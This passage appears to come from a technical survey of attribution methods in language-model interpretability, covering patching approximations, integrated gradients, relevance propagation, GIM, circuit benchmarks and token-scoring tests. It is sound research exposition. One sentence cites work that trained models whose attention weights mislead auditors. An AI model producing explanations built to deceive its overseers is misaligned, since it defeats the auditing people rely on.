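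A second version of Guided-AP learns from earlier prompts of the same task which attention heads tend to have large errors, and verifies those heads on new prompts. With 16 measurements per prompt, the average error on IOI was 12% lower than with ordinary verification in Qwen3-8B but 29% higher in Qwen2.5-7B. On factual recall it was about 20% higher in both models, because the largest estimates already indicated where the largest errors were. Where learning helped with 16 measurements, Zhang and colleagues project that it would take between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts to make up for the initial measurements. That range includes a variant that learns from curvature instead of exact patches.

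Past errors were more useful for correcting a head's average score over many prompts. On factual recall, adding each measured head's average past error reduced the error of these averages by 75% to 79% compared with plain attribution patching, without any patching on the new prompts. But the same correction increased the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. The earlier measurements mainly covered heads on prompts where their estimates were large, and a head's errors may differ on other prompts.

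## Integrated gradients and modified backward passes

A single gradient describes the metric only near the activation where it is computed. Integrated gradients average the gradient over many points between the corrupted and clean prompts. Other methods still use one backward pass but change its rules for computing the gradient.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to score a network's inputs. The method starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for missing information, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$. Input $i$ gets the score

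$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way travelled. In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a handful of evenly spaced points.

In the earlier example of $y = x_1 x_2$, $x_1$ moves from 1 to 4 and $x_2$ moves from 1 to 3. The gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages 2 along the way, so $x_1$ scores $3 \times 2 = 6$. The gradient for $x_2$ is $x_1$, which averages 2.5, so $x_2$ scores $2 \times 2.5 = 5$. The two scores add up to 11, the actual change in $y$.

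The scores always sum to the metric at the input minus the metric at the baseline, a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule. At each point on the path, the metric's rate of change is the sum over inputs of the gradient times that input's rate of change, and integrating this rate along the path gives the total change. Averaging the gradients also handles saturation, because the path crosses the steep part of the function. For the saturated attention weight in the previous section, integrated gradients gives the true drop of 0.498.

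Completeness determines the sum of the scores but not how to divide it. In the example, a baseline of (0, 0) gives scores of 6 and 6. A path from (1, 1) that changes $x_2$ before $x_1$ gives 9 and 2, the other division mentioned earlier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists zeros, the average input, a random training example and a blurred image among the usual baselines, and concludes that no method of this kind is free of such assumptions. When a study already has prompt pairs, the corrupted prompt is the obvious baseline. The points between the two prompts are still artificial, since a vector halfway between the embeddings of "Mary" and "Alice" is not the embedding of any word.

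A complete score may also give no information about changes other than the one from the baseline. Suppose $m = (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is 2 at the input and 0 at the baseline. The metric is 1 at both points, so the score is 0, although a small increase in $x$ from 2 raises the metric at a rate of 2. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general result by Bilodeau and colleagues. If a method's scores are complete, and its scores for a sum of two metrics equal the sums of its scores for each, the method can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how the output responds to local changes.

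### One component at a time or all at once

The same averaging works for a component inside the model. One can blend only that component's activation from clean to corrupted, keep everything else clean, and average the gradient along the way. With enough steps, the result is the exact patching effect, because integrating the gradient recovers the total change.

This method is useful as a reference, but it doesn't save compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head take 10,240 backward passes for each prompt, which *When Attribution Patching Lies* puts at about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching each head directly takes only 1,024 forward passes and needs no approximation. Ten steps may also be too few. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the average error for the five most important heads was still 40.6%, almost the same as with the five-step curvature correction.

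To save computation, Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP-IG in 2024, which combines edge attribution patching (EAP) with integrated gradients. All edges share one path with $S$ steps:

$$\hat{s}(A \to B) = \big(A(x) - A(x')\big) \cdot \frac{1}{S} \sum_{k=1}^{S} \nabla_{\text{input of } B}\; m\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{S}(x - x')\Big)$$

The method differs from edge attribution patching only in the gradient factor. It takes $S$ forward and backward passes per prompt pair, regardless of how many edges the model has.

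Descriptions of EAP-IG differ on whether the path interpolates inputs or activations. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the version in the formula, which blends the token embeddings of the two prompts and runs the model normally on the result. The model computes every activation from the blended embeddings, so each activation usually follows a curved route. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for finding circuits, describes a straight line between the corrupted and clean activations. Activations interpolated this way may together form a state that no input produces.

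In both versions, other components change along with the one being scored. The gradient for one component then depends on how far the others have moved, so its score includes part of its interaction with them. For $y = x_1 x_2$, adding more steps to EAP-IG brings its scores closer to 6 and 5, not to 9 and 8, the effects of patching each input alone.

### Conductance

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out another problem with the version that blends inputs. It weights the gradients at all steps equally, as if the activation moved at constant speed. But an activation may barely change in the first half of the path and change a lot in the second, in which case the gradients from the second half should count for more. Their alternative, conductance, multiplies each gradient by the distance the activation $a$ actually moves in that step:

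$$\text{IG} = \frac{a^S - a^0}{S} \sum_{k=0}^{S-1} \frac{\partial m(x^k)}{\partial a} \qquad\qquad \text{Conductance} = \sum_{k=0}^{S-1} \frac{\partial m(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

Here $x^k$ is the blended input at step $k$, and $a^k$ is the activation it produces. Both formulas need the same gradients, so conductance takes no more computation.

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance has a property they call additive order preservation, which integrated gradients lack. The property applies when the metric is a sum of separate branches, each depending on one activation. It requires that if replacing one activation changes the metric more than replacing another, the first activation gets the larger absolute score.

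Integrated gradients can rank activations in the wrong order. For example, suppose the input $x$ moves from 0 to 1, the first activation is $x^2$, and the second is $x$. The metric is the square of the first activation plus 0.8 times the second.

| | First branch | Second branch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching effect | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.8 | 1.47 |
| Conductance | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

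Integrated gradients rank the second branch above the first because the first activation changes mostly late in the path, where the gradient is high. The scores also don't add up to 1.8, because completeness holds for the input, which moves in a straight line, but not for hidden activations that change unevenly. Conductance integrates along each activation's actual path, so it gives the exact effect of every branch.

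The proof covers only additive branches, where components don't interact and the effects of patching them one at a time already sum to the total effect. Wu and colleagues argue that this case is still informative because the residual stream is a sum and any smooth function is approximately additive for small changes. But scores are hard to interpret because components interact, and the theorem provides no guarantee when they do.

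They also tested conductance on four models and three tasks by finding circuits on several random samples of 1,000 prompts. Circuits from different samples overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Their faithfulness was comparable, so the practical gain so far is that the circuits vary less between samples.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces the gradient with a rule for passing credit backwards. It starts with the metric's value, called relevance, and divides it among the inputs of the last layer, then those of the layer before, and so on. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, a property called conservation.

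In a linear layer, each unit $j$ divides its relevance in proportion to what its inputs contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj}}\, R_j$$

If two inputs contribute 6 and 2 to a unit with a relevance of 4, they receive 3 and 1. Implementations add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator so that it can't be close to zero.

Proportional division doesn't work for a product, because neither factor contributes a separate amount. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers that Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, splits the relevance equally between the two factors. An attention head's output is a product of attention weights and values, so each gets half. AttnLRP then passes the weights' relevance back through the softmax to the attention scores, and splits the scores' relevance equally between the queries and keys. An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the weights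 as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values.

For the softmax step, AttnLRP uses a first-order approximation. If $a_i$ is the attention score of position $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, then

$$R(a_i) = a_i \Big(R(w_i) - w_i \sum_j R(w_j)\Big)$$

Suppose two positions each have a score of 1, so each has a weight of 0.5, and the weights have relevances of 4 and 2. The formula gives the scores relevances of 1 and −1. If both scores are 3 instead, the weights and the output are the same, but the scores' relevances become 3 and −3. The rule depends on the absolute size of the scores, although the softmax depends only on their differences.

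You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, found a similar problem with splitting products in half. They take $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with values 2, 3 and 4, so the output and the total relevance are 24. A network can compute this product in two ways:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance for $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Relevance for $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
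| Integrated gradients from zero, either way | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Effect of setting one input to zero, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In the first network, $x_3$ gets half of 24, and the other two inputs split the remaining half. In the second, $x_1$ gets half. Both networks compute the same function and conserve relevance, but the rule gives the most relevance to a different input in each. It assumes that the order of multiplication is related to importance.

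A standard transformer doesn't allow this choice of order because the softmax comes between the two products in attention, but linear attention does because it omits the softmax. You et al. trained small linear-attention networks on images of handwritten digits and found that the two orders gave scores that were not fully correlated. For standard transformers, the example mainly shows that the equal split is a convention, since conservation alone would allow many other splits.

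### Relevance patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combine these rules with attribution patching. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the activation difference and replaces the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from relevance propagation:

$$\hat{s}_{\text{RelP}}(c) = \big(c(x) - c(x')\big) \cdot \rho_c$$

To compute $\rho_c$, one runs an ordinary backward pass on a partly frozen model. The changes for each kind of layer are:

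| Part of the model | Change in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Hold the scale constant |
| Activation function, such as $x\,\Phi(x)$ | Hold $\Phi(x)$ constant |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Product of two signals in a gated MLP | Multiply the gradient by one half |
| Linear layer | Use a standard LRP rule, the simplest of which changes nothing |

RelP takes no more passes than attribution patching. Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching in eight models with up to seven billion parameters, using 100 IOI prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt swapped the two names. RelP agreed better with exact patching across these models, and the improvement was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching.

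A few extreme estimates are enough to make this kind of correlation very low, and attribution patching is known to work badly for large activations such as whole MLP outputs. The second figure therefore doesn't mean that the method ranked those outputs at random. For the same reason, a correlation of 0.956 mainly shows that RelP got the largest effects about right.

Holding the attention weights constant also removes every route through queries and keys. The S-inhibition heads act through such a route, so RelP can capture only their effects through other routes. It can miss these heads and still have a high overall correlation.

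### Softmax self-repair

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) keep the route through the attention weights but argue that the ordinary gradient underestimates its contribution. In their example, a head attends to three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The values at those positions are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1$.

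A small increase in the first attention score raises the first weight at a rate of $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25$. Because the weights must sum to one, it lowers the second weight at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Both positions carry the value 1, so the two changes cancel and the gradient is zero. In general, if $g_k$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to weight $w_k$, the gradient for attention score $a_j$ is

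$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j} = w_j \sum_{k \neq j} w_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Each term contains the difference between what two positions would contribute, so the gradient vanishes when all positions with sizeable weights would contribute the same thing, even if the head's output is essential to the answer.

This differs from the saturated attention weight discussed earlier, because a weight of 0.5 lies on the steepest part of the softmax. The zero gradient is accurate here. Removing the first position moves its weight to the second, and the output stays at 1. The output falls to 0 only when both positions are removed and the weight moves to the third. The two attention scores form an OR circuit, so exact patching of either one would also give an effect of zero. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair.

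They looked for it among the most important 1% of attention weights in several models. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gradients. Every input contained such cases, and the average per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

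### The three changes in GIM

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three places and otherwise works like edge attribution patching.

The first change recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which makes the weights more even. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so suppose they are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The gradient for the first score is $0.495 \times 0.01 = 0.005$. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the same formula gives 0.031. The third position carries a different value and now has more weight, so the gradient no longer vanishes. This is a rough substitute for removing both scores together. Edin and colleagues found this method by trial and chose the temperature from results for one model on two datasets.

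Like RelP, the second change treats the scale in each layer normalization as a constant. With the scale fixed, the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda identified as a source of self-repair can't shrink the scores.

The third change corrects double counting in products. Suppose a query and a key both depend on the same number $X = 3$, with $Q = 4X = 12$ and $K = 5X = 15$. Their product is 180, and setting $X$ to zero removes all of it. The gradient is $4 \times 15 + 5 \times 12 = 120$, so gradient times difference gives $3 \times 120 = 360$, twice the true change. The first term counts the full product through the query, and the second counts it again through the key. GIM divides the gradient by two at every such product, which gives 180.

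Halving is exact here only because the replacement value is zero. If the corrupted prompt has $X = 1$, the product falls from 180 to 20, a change of 160. The plain estimate is $2 \times 120 = 240$, and halving it gives 120, which is too low. Averaging the gradient between $X = 1$ and $X = 3$ gives 80, and so the exact change, $2 \times 80 = 160$. Halving also goes wrong when a component affects only the query. In that case the plain gradient is correct, and GIM gives half the effect. Edin and colleagues acknowledge this second problem.

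They removed each change in turn, then tested the resulting scores for input tokens by deleting the highest-scored tokens and measuring how much the output changed. Removing the halving worsened the result in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.09 to 0.63 on a scale where the full method scored 0.42 to 0.83. Removing the higher temperature changed the result by 0.05 or less in 26 of the 30, sometimes improving it. The higher temperature, which is the part of GIM that addresses attention self-repair, therefore seems to contribute least on this test.

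### Rankings on the circuit benchmark

The circuit track of the benchmark MIB combines a method's faithfulness scores at different circuit sizes in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that produce a large logit difference, and the circuit–model distance (CMD) penalizes any departure from the full model's logit difference. Edin and colleagues report these averages over 11 combinations of model and task on the public test set:

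| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM, which uses a single backward pass, clearly leads on CPR but only ties with the better version of EAP-IG on CMD. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, so an average of 2.13 means GIM's circuits often favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. They can do so by leaving out components that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers. CPR rewards a method for recognising these components, while CMD does not use the sign of the scores. Edin and colleagues suggest this explains why GIM leads on only one of the two. They also object to CMD because a method that gives a negative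 component a large score has to include it in the circuit.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks with Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two.

As of September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution, a method from Arora and colleagues, led the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The leaderboard uses a secret test set, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table. In Arora and colleagues' own public tests, the method also beat versions of integrated gradients, GIM and AttnLRP that they had tuned themselves.

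Matryoshka Attribution learns the scores by training instead of deriving them from a formula:

1. Give every component a score of zero.
2. Pick a random circuit size $k$ and turn the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that sum to $k$.
3. Run the model with each component's output blended with its corrupted activation, keeping more of the output where the mask value is higher.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model does better on the clean answer, then repeat from step 2 with a new size and prompt pair.

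Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the scores equal, on average, a form of integrated gradients. Further training adapts each score to the others. For example, it can lower the score of a component that is redundant with a higher-scored one, because the redundant component is of little use in a small circuit.

They also identify two flaws in CPR, the measure on which their method ranks first. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide failures at others. The measure also gives most of its weight to large circuits, which makes it a poor test of whether a method can find a small one. Even adding components in a random order scores about 0.25, because the circuit eventually includes every component.

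### A better circuit from worse single scores

GIM does much worse at estimating the effect of replacing one head. *When Attribution Patching Lies* compared it with plain attribution patching on 13 model-task combinations, and GIM had the larger error on 12. The errors are for the five most important heads, measured as in the previous section.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | GIM |
|---|---|---|
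| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 30.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 77.7% |
| GPT-2 small, range of years | 44.1% | 41.4% |

GIM also made the rankings worse. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it found 74.8% of the true top five heads on average, compared with 87.6% for attribution patching. But in a separate comparison on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%.

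The cause of the larger errors is uncertain. Repeated halving could explain them, since a head whose output passes through the values of two later heads would be credited with only a quarter of its effect. But the paper mentions only the softmax change when describing its GIM baseline, so the tested version may not have included the halving.

The softmax change is enough by itself to make GIM miss this target. In the example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the exact effect of either attention score on its own is zero, so any larger estimate of that effect is wrong. But a circuit needs at least one of the two positions, just as it needs one of two redundant heads. Edin and colleagues write that the right estimate depends on whether a change would affect one attention score or several together, and GIM assumes that it always affects all of them.

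A similar split appears among the relevance rules. In tests on BERT, an older language model, You et al. found that CP-LRP scores matched the effect of deleting one input token more closely than AttnLRP scores did. But AttnLRP did better in tests that delete or insert many tokens in order of their scores.

Even without a softmax, the methods don't aim at the same number. For $y = x_1 x_2$, with clean values of 4 and 3 and corrupted values of 1, they give:

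| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching and attribution patching | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Integrated gradients and conductance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Relevance with an equal split | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Activation difference times half the gradient | 4.5 | 4 | 8.5 |

The first row shows the effect of changing one value alone. The second divides the change of 11 between the two values, and the third divides the whole output of 12, regardless of the corrupted prompt. The scores in the last row, which follow GIM's halving rule, add up to neither total. More computing time would not shrink these differences, because each calculation is already exact for its own definition.

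Accurate estimates of single effects are still useful for finding circuits. *When Attribution Patching Lies* applied its five-step curvature correction to individual edges, and the resulting circuits beat those of edge attribution patching and EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five of six settings. But GIM's published CPR is higher than the corrected method's in five of the six settings and equal in the other, while neither is consistently ahead on CMD. The corrected estimate is the better choice for predicting the effect of replacing one head, and GIM is better for finding a circuit that gives the right answer as strongly as possible.

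## Scores for input tokens: gradients, attention weights and deletion

Every token enters the model as an embedding, so most methods for scoring components can also score tokens. The scores rank the tokens in a prompt by how much they mattered for the answer. But people often want token scores for a single prompt, such as a long document with a question about it, with no matched prompt to supply replacement values. So each method needs another way to define the prompt without the token.

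### What the absence of a token means

| Token score | Calculation | What absence means |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Add up the sizes of the gradient's entries at the token's embedding | Undefined, since the score covers only tiny changes |
| Gradient times input | Dot product of the gradient and the embedding | An embedding of zero, if the metric changes in a straight line on the way there |
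| Integrated gradients | Average gradient along a path from a baseline, times the difference from the baseline | The baseline, such as a zero vector or the embedding of a blank space |
| Erasure | Run the model without the token | A shorter prompt, in which later tokens move up |
| Zero-masking | Run the model with the token's embedding set to zero | A position with no word in it |
| Attention weight | Read off how much a head takes from the token | Undefined, since nothing in the prompt changes |

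These definitions can give the same token very different scores. Suppose a token's embedding is $(2, 1)$ and the gradient there is $(0.5, -1)$. The gradient norm is $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$, so the output is sensitive to the token. Gradient times input is $2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 1 = 0$, so the token seems not to matter. If the baseline is a blank space with the embedding $(1, 1)$ and the gradient is constant along the path, integrated gradients gives 0.5.

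A replacement can also depend on the rest of the text. Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing an absent feature with a fixed reference value from filling it in with a value that is likely given the other features. Replacing "York" in "New York City" with a blank space leaves a strange phrase. Filling the gap with likely words mostly puts "York" back, so the score for "York" is close to zero. The two approaches agree only if the features are independent, but words in a sentence depend on each other.

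In an example from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023), GPT-2 small gives "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have" after "A report about the Impressionists". The verb must agree with "report", but gradient norm, gradient times input and erasure all failed to pick out that word, and they disagreed with each other.

### The dispute over attention weights

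Attention weights are convenient to use as token scores because the model already computes them, and they are positive and sum to one. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether these weights explain predictions. They used recurrent models rather than transformers. A recurrent network processed the text in both directions and produced one vector per word, and a single attention layer took a weighted sum of these vectors to make the prediction.

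If the weights explained the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. In the recurrent networks, the average rank correlation of the weights was only 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and 0.05 to 0.44 with the effects of leaving out one word, depending on the dataset and class. The weights agreed much better with gradients (0.48 to 0.84) in a simpler network that processed each word separately. A likely reason is that a recurrent network mixes neighbouring words into each vector, so a weight on one word's vector is partly a weight on the words around it.

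If attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should also lead to a different prediction. In a negative film review, the model's weights highlighted the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" instead and left the prediction at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the review's weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. They concluded that a picture of the weights doesn't show which words were responsible for the prediction.

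Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second experiment because it searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that weights can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one. Film reviews in the dataset average 179 tokens, and the model reduces each review to one number, so many sets of weights will give the same result.

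They then checked whether the models needed attention. Fixing all attention weights at equal values lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another. We learn little from changing the weights on such tasks, because the model hardly uses them. Attention did matter for diabetes diagnosis, where the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. But models trained from different random starting points already had quite different weights for patients without diabetes, which made the alternative weights less remarkable.

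Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, but the weights differed less than those from the separate searches. They then used the weights to guide a small network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The alternative weights did clearly worse than the original ones on three of four datasets and equally well on the fourth.

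The two papers are compatible. The weights contain useful information about which words matter for a task, but this doesn't show how a particular prediction depended on them. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) adds a practical concern, because it manipulated training to produce models whose actual weights could mislead an auditor.

### Weights and value vectors

In a transformer, an attention weight is only one factor in what a head takes from a token. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position $i$ as

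$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight on token $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is its value vector after the head's output matrix. If one token has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1, it adds a vector of length 0.09. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5, over five times as long.

BERT puts large attention weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Across its heads, these weights had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the length of the separator's vector, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words. Large weights on the separator therefore tended to go with short vectors, so the token contributed little to the heads' output. This supports an earlier suggestion that heads attend to the separator when they have nothing useful to add.

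Kobayashi and colleagues therefore use the length of $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ as the score. This length is a better score than the weight alone, but a long vector may still point in a direction that doesn't affect the answer, or another vector may cancel it.

### Rollout, value zeroing and ALTI-Logit

After the first layer, a token's position contains information from other tokens too, so the weights of a late layer don't refer to single words. Abnar and Zuidema addressed this with attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Rollout averages the weights over all heads in a layer, mixes them equally with the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

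$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Suppose a model has two layers and a prompt has two tokens, and the second token attends to the first with a weight of 0.6 in layer one and 0.2 in layer two. Rollout halves these weights to 0.3 and 0.1. The first token's total share is then 0.1 directly through layer two, plus $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$ through layer one, or 0.37.

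The equal mixture is an assumption, since attention may add much more or much less than the stream already contains. Rollout also ignores the value vectors and MLP blocks. It doesn't depend on the output, so on an IOI prompt it gives the same token scores for "Mary" as for "John". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's internal states develop.

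Rollout has performed poorly on models that generate text. *AtMan* (2023) measured how well token scores identified the relevant passage in a question-answering dataset, and rollout reached an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method. The comparison is somewhat unfair to rollout, because Abnar and Zuidema designed it for models that classify text.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced value zeroing, which scores a token by its measured effect instead of its attention weight. To find how much token $i$ uses token $j$ in a layer, it sets $j$'s value vectors to zero in every head and measures how much the layer's output for $i$ changes. Token $j$ can still receive attention, but it contributes nothing to the heads' outputs. Deleting the token would also remove its keys and queries, which would shift attention among the other tokens. Because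 the method compares outputs of the whole layer, its scores also include the effect of the MLP block.

The paper tested this on sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne" with "do" left blank. Here "pictures" determines the answer. In BERT, which fills such blanks correctly 96% of the time, raw attention weights highlighted the decisive words less than random scores did. Value zeroing highlighted them more than the other methods that measure how tokens mix. But the test assumes that a model with the right answer uses the word a linguist would point to.

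Ferrando and colleagues' ALTI-Logit method links input tokens to a particular output. It calculates how much each position adds to the answer's logit through the attention heads of each layer, then divides that amount among the input tokens according to how much of each token the position contains. In their example, two positions add 10 and 4 logits, and the word "upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second, so "upon" gets $10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$ logits.

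For the "Impressionists" sentence, ALTI-Logit correctly picks out "report". In models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, it ranked the decisive words higher on grammar tasks and IOI than gradient norm, gradient times input and erasure did. A simpler version that treats each position as its original token did about as well, except when the decisive word was far from the prediction.

Like direct logit attribution, ALTI-Logit treats the attention weights as fixed. In an IOI prompt, the second "John" affects the output mainly by making the name movers attend less to that name, and ALTI-Logit's scores leave out this effect. The IOI test couldn't reveal the omission because it counted only "Mary" as the decisive word.

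### Deletion tests

Most text has no single decisive word that a researcher can mark in advance. Token scores therefore usually face two deletion tests:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(\text{full prompt}) - m(\text{prompt without the top tokens})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(\text{full prompt}) - m(\text{top tokens only})$$

Good scores have high comprehensiveness, because deleting the top tokens lowers the answer's probability, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those tokens preserves it. Suppose a model gives a review a 90% probability of being negative if it contains "terrible" or "awful", and 50% otherwise. If a review contains both words and "terrible" ranks first, deleting that word leaves the probability at 90%, so comprehensiveness is 0 for the top token. Keeping only "terrible" also leaves the probability at 90%, so sufficiency is 0, the ideal value. Deleting both words lowers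 the probability to 50%, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.4.

Deleting any token may have some effect, so it helps to compare against deleting random tokens. *XU-RS* (2026), which studies uncertainty in language models, zeroes the embedding of the top-ranked token and subtracts the average effect of doing the same to 20 randomly chosen tokens.

One objection to deleting or blanking out words is that the resulting prompts are unlike anything in the training data. An answer may change because the text has become ungrammatical, even if the deleted word carried no information about the answer. Retraining the model on such prompts would remove this mismatch, but we would then be testing a different model.

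Deletion tests also favour methods that resemble them. Trying every set of five tokens and choosing the one whose removal lowers the prediction's probability most would give the best possible comprehensiveness for that number of tokens, even if the drop came entirely from broken grammar. Scores that represent a missing token with a zero embedding have an advantage when the test also zeroes embeddings. A high result shows that a method predicts the effects of that kind of deletion, but is weaker evidence that it predicts the effects of replacing a word with another sensible one.

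### Results on current models

Edin and colleagues ran both deletion tests on seven instruction-tuned models with one to nine billion parameters. The six datasets covered question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. Averaged over the datasets, the results for two of the models were:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, comprehensiveness | Llama-3.1-8B, sufficiency | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, comprehensiveness | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, sufficiency |
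|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| AttnLRP | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| GIM | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

AttnLRP and GIM, which both change the rules of the backward pass, did far better than the older gradient methods. The difference between the two is small. GIM had higher comprehensiveness in 17 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset where both ran, and AttnLRP in nine. Integrated gradients failed almost completely on five of six datasets in Qwen-2.5-1.5B but worked reasonably well in the 3-billion-parameter version, so a method that works on one model may fail on a similar one. The comparison leaves out methods that delete many combinations of tokens, because they took too much computation.

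Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found a substitute for those methods that takes less compute. Averaging attention weights over heads is unreliable, and the weights become useful only after calibration against measured effects. Their method, AT2, therefore uses actual deletions to learn how much each head's weights should count. It performs as well as methods that need many deletions per prompt. When they used the scores to remove unimportant parts of a text before asking a question about it, the answers improved.

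Methods that pass the same deletion test can still disagree about individual words. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, compared four methods on GPT-2 small. Their own method, UNPACK, traces credit backwards while holding attention weights and neuron activations fixed. Information Flow Routes traces how strongly components feed each other, regardless of which word the model predicts. The test zeroed tokens one after another in ordinary text, once starting with the most important and once with the least. The first column below gives the area between the two resulting probability curves.

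The other columns are for IOI prompts. They show what share of all positive credit for predicting the name in the second clause goes to that name itself. When the name is a repeat, as "John" is, the circuit suppresses it, so its credit should fall.

| Method | Deletion test | Credit if the name is new | Credit if the name is a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 23.9% | 7.3% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 7.2% | 4.8% |
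| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 54.5% | 2.1% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 73.9% | 26.2% |

All four methods passed the deletion test when compared with a random ranking, which scored −0.001. Every method gives a repeated name less credit, but the repeated "John" gets between 2% and 26%, depending on the method. Chen and colleagues point out that no ground truth exists to show which figure is right. They also distinguish such contributions from causal effects, because some first-layer components received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the task.

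### Random-weight checks

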